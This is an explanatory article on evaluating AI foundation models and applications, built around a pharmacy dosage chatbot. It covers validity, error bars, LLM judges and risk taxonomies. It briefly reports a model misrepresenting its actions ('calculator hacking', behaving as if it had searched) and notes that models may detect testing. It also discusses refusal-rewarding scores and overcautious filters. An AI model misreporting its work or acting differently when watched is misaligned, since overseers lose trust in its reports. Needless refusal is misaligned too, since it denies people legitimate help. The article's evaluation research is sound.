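# Evaluating foundation models and the applications built on them, and explaining their harms to the public

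## Foundation models, their applications and what can be tested

A foundation model is an AI model that an organisation, its developer, trains on a very broad body of data so that people can adapt it to many uses. An application is a product built on such a model, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses GPT-5 and ChatGPT to illustrate the difference (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is an application (a "system" in the report's terms) that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The organisation that offers an application is its deployer, which may be the developer itself, as with ChatGPT, or a different firm that pays for access to the model.

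Evaluation means measuring what a model or application does and what effects it has. Safety evaluation is the part that deals with harm. Many people who need the results, such as regulators, hospital managers and users, are not specialists, so the subject also includes explaining the results to them.

Developers make a foundation model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly the model's internal parts act on one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward the outputs they want, which may include refusals of dangerous requests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, so people have to run the model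 to find out what it will do with a particular question.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason so many firms build on a model someone else has trained. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study of evaluation by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warns that a failure in one model could spread to hundreds of applications built on it.

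### A health chatbot, part by part

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer everyday health questions. It rents a general model and builds the chatbot around it from standard parts. A parent writes that their child has a fever and asks how much liquid paracetamol to give. The right number of millilitres depends on the child's age or weight, what the child has already taken and the strength of the syrup, which varies. The model on its own may well give a sound answer, but it may also give one that is fluent and wrong, known as a hallucination.

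The company's first addition is a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the application places ahead of every conversation. It might direct the model to ask about weight and strength before giving any dose, and to send anyone who describes an overdose to the emergency services. A system prompt can also make the application less safe. A marketing department might ordinarily ask for "Be brief and reassuring", but that instruction could lead the model to skip the question about the bottle. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that, with the same weights, passed 54.25% of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, without a system prompt and 93% with one. This is one small model on one benchmark, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others.

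The next step is retrieval, in which the application searches a store of documents, here the pharmacy's leaflets, for each question and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The model can then base its answer on the leaflet, which makes invented doses less likely. But if the search returns the leaflet for the stronger syrup, the chatbot may give a wrong dose and cite a genuine source for it. Testing the model alone would not catch this, because the fault is in the search.

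The company might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the company's own examples, such as past exchanges between pharmacists and customers. This changes the weights, so the model is no longer the one the developer tested. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, warn that adapting a model to a task or a preferred style can compromise its safety. They also found that conclusions about the effect can change with the choice of benchmark and judge, partly because fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text that automated judges rate unreliably. The pharmacy therefore has good reason to test again after fine-tuning, but no single test would establish whether the model is still safe. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight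 Foundation Models* (2026) offers a template for the safety document that accompanies a model anyone can download. The template includes a notice that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to models derived from the original, and it requires whoever fine-tunes the model to supply new evaluations.

Filters are separate programs that check text going into or out of the model and block some of it. An output filter could block any dose above the leaflet's maximum. An input filter that reacts to the word "overdose" could block a question from a parent whose child has just drunk half the bottle. Filters also make it harder to tell what a score measures. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark on which a refusal earns 1 and full compliance with a harmful request earns 0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, entirely because moderation software blocked every attack prompt before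 it reached the models. These scores don't show how either model would behave behind a different filter.

The remaining models in that benchmark scored between 0.17 and 0.89 overall, and many scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries, such as medicine. A pharmacy should be careful with that figure too, because the scale rewards refusal. A health chatbot that refused every question would score well, even though its purpose is to give advice.

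A tool is a program that the model can call on, such as a calculator or a search engine. A dose calculator would prevent slips in arithmetic. With an ordering tool, the chatbot could put the wrong syrup in the customer's basket as well as recommend it. The Ada Lovelace Institute adopts a distinction from Lee Sharkey and colleagues between a system's absolute capabilities, which are everything it could do given any tools and access, and its contextual capabilities, which are what it can do now with the tools and access it has. A deployer who connects a new tool to a system expands its contextual capabilities without changing the model.

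The last component is the interface, which can show the dose in large type beside the medicine's strength, or cut the answer off after two lines on a phone screen and hide a warning in the third. The outcome also depends on the parent, who is not part of the product. A parent who forgets to mention a cold remedy that also contained paracetamol may get a correct answer to an incomplete question, and the child may get too much paracetamol.

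### Hazard, harm and risk

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies established safety engineering terms to advanced AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is damage to a person, a group or society at large. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The chatbot's wrong dosage advice is a hazard, and the resulting injury to the child is a harm.

Hazard and risk can differ greatly, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a chatbot gets one dosage answer in a thousand wrong and 50,000 parents ask it in a month, 50 of them get a wrong answer. If nine in ten of those parents check the label before giving the medicine, five children receive a wrong dose, and the harm to them depends on the size of the error. A test that puts questions to the chatbot can estimate its error rate, provided that the questions resemble what parents really type, but it can't estimate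 the other figures. With the same error rate, the risk would be much lower if a pharmacist read every reply before it was sent.

A pharmacist could probably list the main hazards of a pharmacy chatbot in an afternoon, but what belongs on such a list for a general model is disputed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

### The kinds of test, and who runs them

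Testers and researchers draw on several kinds of evidence about such hazards and harms:

- A benchmark puts a fixed set of test items to every system and scores the answers by a fixed rule; developers and academics run most of them, and the scores often end up on public leaderboards where anyone can compare models.
- In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, for example by coaxing a lethal dose out of the chatbot; developers use their own staff, hired experts or crowd workers, and are usually the first to read what they find.
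- A test of a finished application covers the whole product, with its instructions, documents and filters in place, and the deployer is both the natural tester and the natural reader.
- In an experiment with people, researchers might give some participants the chatbot and others an ordinary search engine, then compare what the two groups decide, mainly for other researchers and for regulators to read.
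- Field testing lets ordinary people use the system for ordinary purposes while the deployer or an outside evaluator records what happens, so that whoever commissioned the test can decide what to change.
- Monitoring follows an application after its release, through usage records that the developer and deployer hold and that outsiders seldom get to read.
- An incident report describes one case in which a system did harm or nearly did; companies, journalists or users can write one, and public collections such as the AI Incident Database make many of them available to everybody.

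Developers describe their own tests in a system card, the document they publish with a model. The card is not itself a test, but a firm that rents the model may have little other information about it.

Who pays for an evaluation also matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls an evaluation first-party when an organisation tests its own model or product, second-party when a buyer or another body with a commercial interest in the model has it tested, and third-party when the tester is outside that relationship. Independence in this formal sense does not guarantee rigour. A consultant working for a prospective buyer has good reason to look for faults. A consultant hired by the developer counts as a third party, but the developer may want a severe test or just a good result to show.

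### Three layers of evaluation

Most of these methods predate any common way to describe how much real-world context each one covers. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer, proposed one in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They sort evaluations into three layers, each adding more context.

The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers whether the system works for the people who use it, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether users come to rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only once very many people use a system.

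Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it, where they read it, and whether the application marks its content as machine-made. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on factors such as fact-checking bodies and how people share news. For the pharmacy chatbot, the three measurements might be the share of dosage answers that are correct, the share of parents who then pour the right amount, and the change in poisoning cases across a region after thousands of families stop calling a pharmacist.

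The idea comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that no longer judges a whole system by the combined results of checks on its components. Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers or put them in chronological order, and they accept that the boundaries between them are gradual. Red teaming, for instance, tests capability, but a record of how hard the tester had to work is also evidence about human interaction. Weidinger and colleagues give developers the main responsibility for capability tests. Firms that build applications are best placed to study their users, and governments and other outside bodies are best placed to study systemic impact.

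The group then collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that its members and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, and assigned each one to a layer. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a summary of the work for general readers, reports that 85.6% of the evaluations addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

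These percentages are out of date, and even for 2023 they need some care. They describe published methods, so they do not show how often anyone used them, and they leave out companies' unpublished studies of users. A question set written in a week may count for as much as a year of fieldwork. The collection also depended on what one group knew. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, addressed that last weakness by searching academic databases systematically, though only for publications in English. They reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and found the same "context gap", with few studies of human interaction or systemic impact. Much the same team did both reviews, so the second is not an independent check, but it makes it unlikely that the imbalance came only from how the first list was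 compiled.

### Why testing the model is not enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute examined evaluations from a regulatory perspective. Between January and April 2024, it interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed the literature. Its researchers concluded that nobody can tell from evaluations alone whether a foundation model, or a product built on one, will be safe in real use.

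Part of the reason, as the pharmacy example showed, is that small changes to an application can alter its behaviour unpredictably, and fine-tuning can override safety features that the developer built in. The institute contrasts this with paracetamol, which is produced as millions of uniform tablets with known uses and risks. Each deployment of an AI system may be different, so a fault in one version may be absent from another. Many of the interviewees also agreed that an evaluation can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe.

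They disagreed about the remedy. Some thought that tests of general models could become informative if researchers understood much better how the models work and how test results relate to later effects. Others held that a safety test makes no sense until someone has said what the system is for. One of them pointed to nuclear energy, aviation and healthcare, where evaluators concentrate on the failures that matter in a given use. This second view seems more useful to anyone deciding whether to offer a chatbot to worried parents. Testing the model is still worthwhile, because a fault in the model can reach every product built on it, and a deployer may be unable to fix it.

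Only sixteen interviews support this conclusion, and the models of early 2024 are long out of date, but the conclusion still holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

The burden of testing then falls on deployers. One academic told the Ada Lovelace Institute that a deployer in a high-stakes field should run its own evaluation unless an earlier one is close enough to its use to be predictive, and that often no such evaluation exists. Yet testing requires money and expertise, which smaller organisations in particular lack, and a pharmacy chain may employ nobody who has designed such a test.

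## What a test score can and cannot support

A pharmacy chain that can't test a chatbot itself will probably rely on someone else's score. Suppose the model it wants to rent answers a benchmark's 1,200 questions about medicines, and 60 of the answers break the benchmark's safety rules. The violation rate is 5%. A newspaper then reports that the pharmacy's new chatbot endangers one family in twenty.

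The case is invented, but the step from score to headline is a common one. It depends on five premises:

1. The test questions represent the hazard. They don't if their writers took them from medical exams while real parents type half a sentence at three in the morning and leave out the child's weight. A list of questions can also miss rare events and harms that nobody thought of.
2. The scoring is right. A grader may pass a wrong dose because the answer sounds confident, or fail a correct one because it lacks a disclaimer.
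3. The model behaves in use as it did in the test. It may not if the developer has since updated it, if the test questions were in its training data, if real conversations run to twenty messages, or if the model can tell that it is being tested.
4. The application does not change that behaviour, although its system prompt, documents and filters all can.
5. The behaviour leads to harm, which it need not do if parents check the label.

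In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general form as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. They study benchmarks for predictive models, such as image classifiers, but the same logic applies here. They also borrow the testing theorist Michael Kane's comparison of an inference to a bridge, in which each step is a span and one failed span can be enough to bring down the conclusion. Extra evidence for a strong span does not help a weak one, so the pharmacy would learn nothing about what parents do with the answers by doubling the number of test questions.

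On this account, validity is a property of the inference drawn from a test, not of the test itself. The same 5% may be good evidence that the model breaks these rules on roughly one in twenty questions of this kind, but very poor evidence for the headline. Basing a decision on the score requires further justification. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether a rule for acting on a score reflects the real benefits and drawbacks, treats groups fairly and avoids bad effects on the wider system. For example, a rule that banned any chatbot with a 5% violation rate might send parents to a worse source of advice.

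Inferences from a test score go wrong in two main ways, which researchers describe as failures of construct validity and external validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after, so it concerns the questions and the scoring. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions, so it concerns how the model and the application behave later.

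### From a loose concept to a number

Much of construct validity is settled before anyone writes a test question. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring disputed concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. They adapt a four-level method from that work.

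Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The researchers start with a background concept, which covers every group and everything people might mean by "demeaning". They narrow it to a systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to things they can observe. They might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a set of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Next they build the instrument, which consists of annotators, written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a rule for adding up the patterns found in each output. They then apply the instrument to a sample of outputs to get the measurements, which are the scores.

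Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets different people judge each. A disabled person needs no technical training to object that the list leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". If such choices appear only in scoring code, few outsiders will find them. The pharmacy must also decide whether "dangerous dosage advice" includes a dose too low to work, or a correct dose from a chatbot that never asked how strong the syrup was. Each decision changes the violation rate even though the model stays the same.

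According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a loose concept to a tool for measuring it. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping. The crowdworkers who helped build them had only high-level definitions, and had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

Abstract concepts have no agreed answer key, so the method uses several kinds of evidence instead of a single check. Evaluators ask whether the measure looks reasonable, covers the important parts of the concept, agrees with other sound measures of it, and predicts the events it should. They also consider what happens to people when somebody uses the measure. Finally, they check that it differs from measures of other things, which is a particular problem for safety benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*,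 a European Commission review of about 110 critical publications by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A rising "safety" score may therefore partly reflect general improvement in the model.

Wallach and colleagues argue from examples and do not compare evaluations built this way with ordinary ones. They give good reasons to expect clearer scores, but they do not show that these scores predict harm any better.

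### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial measure of how far published benchmarks fall short of this standard. The review began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it claimed to measure, the tasks and scoring it used, and the evidence given for the claim.

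Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So about three benchmarks in five had either no definition or a contested one. Contested definitions were typical of alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts as people intend and commonly target "harmlessness".

Many benchmarks also used convenience sampling, taking whatever questions were easily available. It was the only method in 12.3% of cases. According to the results section, another 27.0% used it in part, but the recommendations give 27.0% as the total, so the true share is between 27% and 39%. For example, maths exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on their questions does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

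Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the phenomenon and say what the definition leaves out;
- measure that phenomenon alone, for example by checking whether models lose marks merely for formatting an answer wrongly;
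- sample questions so that they represent the whole task;
- state the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for contamination, meaning test questions that leak into training data, by keeping some questions secret;
- report sample sizes and uncertainty, and compare models statistically;
- study the errors that models make, to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else;
- argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid for its purpose.

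The percentages are approximate. One main reviewer coded each article. Two people coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, and only 8.1% of its sample dealt with alignment.

The figures mostly describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if nobody has argued that it is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites a review of 445 benchmarks to argue that a lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues examined one popular benchmark, GSM8K, in detail and judged it generally valid for school maths problems, although leaked questions had probably raised its scores and its link to "logical reasoning" was less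 clear.

### Putting a number on construct validity

Ryan Kearns, the second author of that review, also tried to estimate construct validity statistically in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Psychologists infer a hidden trait from the way answers to many questions rise and fall together, and the thesis applies a similar method to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles.

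Larger models tend to do better at almost everything. When Kearns used psychologists' standard method, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared, and this "ability" tracked model size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several hidden capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with room for measurement error. It produced three main capabilities, which Kearns links to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of many steps. It also did better than a version without size on two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity.

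The practical gain is less certain. The new model predicted scores on puzzles left out of the analysis with a lower average error than its main rival (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A version that left out size but rescaled the scores in the same way found nearly the same three capabilities, so much of their separation may come from the rescaling. The thesis offers a way to examine whether ten "safety" benchmarks measure one thing or several, but Kearns has not yet applied it to safety data.

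### Sixty violations in 1,200 prompts

Even with well-chosen questions and flawless scoring, the pharmacy's 5% would be uncertain, because another 1,200 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different number of violations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard calculation. For answers that either pass or fail, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of questions. The pharmacy's standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,200), or about 0.63 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed share, from 3.8% to 6.2%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

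The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Benchmark writers often produce them in groups, such as a dozen wordings of one scenario, and a model that mishandles one wording will probably mishandle others. In the extreme case, the 1,200 prompts are 100 scenarios in 12 wordings each, and the model gets all 12 right or all 12 wrong. The 60 violations then amount to five bad scenarios out of 100, and the interval widens to between 0.7% and 9.3%. That interval is itself doubtful, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of formula when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 2.2% to 11.2%.

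Real benchmarks usually lie between full independence and this extreme. Miller compared standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an allowance for related questions. The allowance made the standard error 1.10 times as large on one reading test, 3.05 times as large on another, and 1.88 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into many languages. A standard error 3.05 times as large would widen the pharmacy's interval to 1.2%–8.8%.

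Scoring errors shift the estimate as well as widening the interval. Many benchmarks use a second language model as a judge, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for the judge's mistakes using two error rates. Suppose the judge misses 20% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. If the true violation rate is t, the judge will flag 0.80t + 0.02(1 − t) of all answers. If it flags 5%, the true rate is about 3.8%. False alarms outnumber misses here because there are about 25 harmless answers for every violation.

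But the judge's error rates are themselves estimates, usually based on a sample that people have graded by hand. If the judge wrongly flagged four of the 200 harmless answers in that sample, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from 0.8% to 5%. The corrected violation rate would be 5.3% at the low end of that range and zero at the high end, where false alarms alone would explain all 60 violations. Sampling error in the 1,200 questions adds further uncertainty.

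An overall accuracy figure can also hide whether an LLM judge makes mostly one kind of error, or makes many of its errors on a few items. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether answers contained required elements. It marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present and 0.1% of the present elements as missing, and 25 of its 85 errors were on five of the 130 checklist items.

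### The cascade between model and user

Even if we knew a model's exact violation rate, we would not know how the finished application behaves. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that evaluators tend to test either the model or the whole application, and so overlook what happens in between. They call this process the cascade. Components pass inputs and outputs to one another, and each can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effects of the others.

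Their illustration is a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. The employer then receives a formal report about a passing complaint. A test of the language model alone would find that it responded sensibly to the crisis described in its input. A test of the whole chatbot might catch the overreaction, but it could not easily show which part caused it.

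Several organisations may control parts of such a chain, and typically none of them can see all of it. The chain can also change from one request to the next, especially when an AI agent chooses its own tools. Neumann and Singh want auditors to supplement tests of models by tracing how data changes at each handover, varying the configuration, and checking whether safety components still work in combination.

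The proposal is a research agenda, and the workplace chatbot is a thought experiment. Neumann and Singh do not estimate how often interactions of this kind cause harm, or how much work it would take to look for them. It could take a lot, since five components with three possible settings each already make 243 combinations. The pharmacy can still use the idea now by recording what each component received and passed on, so that someone can later trace the source of a wrong dose.

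### The case for imperfect benchmarks

Wallach and colleagues have heard people defend current evaluations by saying that they may be flawed, but they "kind of work" and everyone uses them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a much stronger version of this defense in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts the critics' charges, including gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, but argues that benchmarks have still driven a great deal of progress because rankings of models hold up even where their scores do not.

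The best evidence on what a test score can support comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt its test set with new pictures, using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were therefore good enough for choosing the better of two models, but not for estimating accuracy on photographs in general.

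Comparisons are also more precise when both models answer the same questions. Suppose a second model commits violations on 78 of the pharmacy's 1,200 prompts, or 6.5%. If the two models answered separate sets of independent questions, the 95% interval for the 1.5-point gap would run from −0.4 to 3.4 points, so there might be no real difference. If they answered the same questions and tended to fail on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.5, the interval under Miller's method for paired results would run from 0.2 to 2.8 points. The first model then looks safer on this test, even though its own rate remains uncertain.

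This is a good argument for keeping common benchmarks, but it is weaker for today's language models than for image classifiers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) notes that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data. Language models train on different and largely unknown text, and Hardt concedes that a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". The suggested remedy is to give every model the same preparation before testing it. Hardt also concedes that the stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a weak model can change the order at the top. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias in an automated judge can put the wrong one ahead.

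A ranking can help the pharmacy choose between two models, but not decide whether either is safe enough for parents. Regulators would also need more than a ranking to decide which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, a decision that Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help with.

Tracking progress over time requires a benchmark that stays the same and still separates the models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) calls benchmarks indispensable, but cites an analysis of 60 widely used ones in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together for small gaps to mean much. The scoring must also stay the same. If a developer reports that violations fell from 6.5% to 5% between two versions of a model but also changed the judge, the drop may be due to the new judge rather than the new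 model.

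## Harms that no list of tests covers

A benchmark can track only the harms its designers thought to ask about. The pharmacy's 1,200 questions are all about medicines, so a perfect score would not show how the chatbot answers a teenager who wants help with a crash diet, or what happens to a lonely customer who talks to it every night. If the pharmacy added questions on both, the list would still be incomplete.

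The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general models have such diverse uses and risks that tests before release cannot anticipate every future failure. Some failures are also so odd that it's hard to imagine anyone writing a test for them beforehand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called "calculator hacking", in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

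Other harms can arise even when every answer is correct. After a year of asking the chatbot about every cough, a parent may no longer have the confidence to judge a fever alone. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that dependency and loss of skill build up over months, so fixed tests of content before release cannot detect them even in principle. That seems right for any test that grades one answer at a time, though researchers can follow users for months. Some harms appear only across a society. A chatbot may help each student who uses it write a better essay while making the country's essays more alike.

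People also disagree about what counts as harm. The annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, mostly agreed on which texts were safe and which were harmful, but agreed much less on which were "sensitive". *PluriHarms* (2026) found that such disagreement follows patterns that depend on who is judging and what kind of harm is at issue, so adding annotators would not necessarily settle it. A test that asks only "Is this harmful?" also leaves each annotator to decide whose harm counts. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators rated how harmful AI-generated images were to themselves and, separately, to other people. The gap between the two ratings was about a third as large among Black annotators as among White annotators.

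### Three taxonomies of risk

Researchers have tried to sort these risks or harms into taxonomies, which are sets of named categories. Three of these taxonomies started from quite different material.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of AI risks from existing ones. The team, led from MIT, searched the literature, asked experts for suggestions, and kept 74 documents that classify AI risks in general. The March 2026 version lists 1,725 risks from these documents and sorts them by cause (who or what caused the risk, whether on purpose, and when) and by domain, with seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. Some subdomains cover slow or society-wide harms, such as loss of human agency and the devaluation of human effort.

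*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* draws 314 detailed risk categories from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the EU, the US and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. It groups them into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harms into nine main types and 69 subtypes. It draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection. Volunteers drafted categories, tried them out on real cases, and revised the definitions wherever annotators classified the same case differently.

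Much of the difference between the three taxonomies comes from their starting material. Company policies mostly forbid things that users might do, so a taxonomy built on them will tend to miss harms that occur when nobody breaks a rule. No company policy in the 2024 comparison mentioned the disempowerment of workers, although a 2023 White House executive order did (President Trump revoked it in 2025). Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately kept to near-term and documented harms, so their taxonomy is unlikely to include a harm that nobody has reported. The MIT team can find only what earlier writers noticed. Just 7% of their source frameworks included risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% included the welfare of AI systems. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) found a similar pattern in governance frameworks. They broadly agree on bias, privacy and security, but only those written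 specifically for AI agents cover agents well.

Companies can prohibit the same category of harm but disagree about what it includes. Every company in the 2024 comparison prohibited harassment, which the taxonomy divides into 11 kinds, such as bullying, threats and doxxing. No company named more than six of them.

A longer list of harms doesn't necessarily raise coverage, which is the share of possible harms that a set of tests would reveal. Merging all the lists would certainly help evaluators remember things they had forgotten, because the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed cover on average only eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. But a category adds no coverage unless there is a test for it, and splitting harassment into 11 kinds adds ten entries but no new harm. The MIT repository also doesn't record how likely or how severe each risk is, so simply counting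 entries would give plagiarism the same weight as a pandemic. Some entries arguably should not be on the list. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* points out that Chinese rules against content such as "undermining national unity" amount to censorship.

A very large set of questions can also leave whole categories untested. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of model capabilities and tendencies in the EU's Code of Practice, which guides developers on complying with the AI Act. Of the questions that matched anything on the list, an average of 61.6% per benchmark concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The sample was only six benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning, so other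 benchmarks may test for these things.

### No failures in 12,000 prompts

Even when a harm is on the list, a test that finds no violations doesn't rule out many failures. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier runs 12,000 test prompts and finds no violations. The usual formula for the standard error then gives zero, which wrongly suggests that the true violation rate is certainly zero.

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate p could be before a clean result became surprising. If the prompts are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − p, so all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

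(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model passes 12,000 test prompts without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3/12,000, or 0.025%. If people have 10 million conversations a day with applications built on the model, and each conversation carries the same risk as one test prompt, a failure rate at the bound would produce 2,500 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the supplier would need 30 million test prompts without a failure. This calculation is valid only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses 20% of them, the bound rises to about 0.031%, or about 3,100 failures a day.

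The calculation depends on the test prompts being a random sample of real use, which they usually aren't. Test writers often pick prompts that are unusually likely to cause failures, and then the real failure rate may be far below the bound. It may be far above the bound if they write tidy questions in good English.

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to get closer to a random sample by replaying real conversations. They took users' past conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. Across several releases, when the rate of one kind of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the categories that OpenAI's older tests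 also covered, the replays were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

The team's estimates of the rates themselves were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for calculator hacking, which the team predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test setup and the live product, and expect that those differences can be fixed.

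Even this sample left out ChatGPT's business customers, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from applications that other firms build on the model, such as a pharmacy's chatbot. It can also miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

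The rule of three applies to a failure that testers already know to look for. To estimate how often they will encounter a kind of failure they have never seen, testers can use a different calculation, which Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to find.

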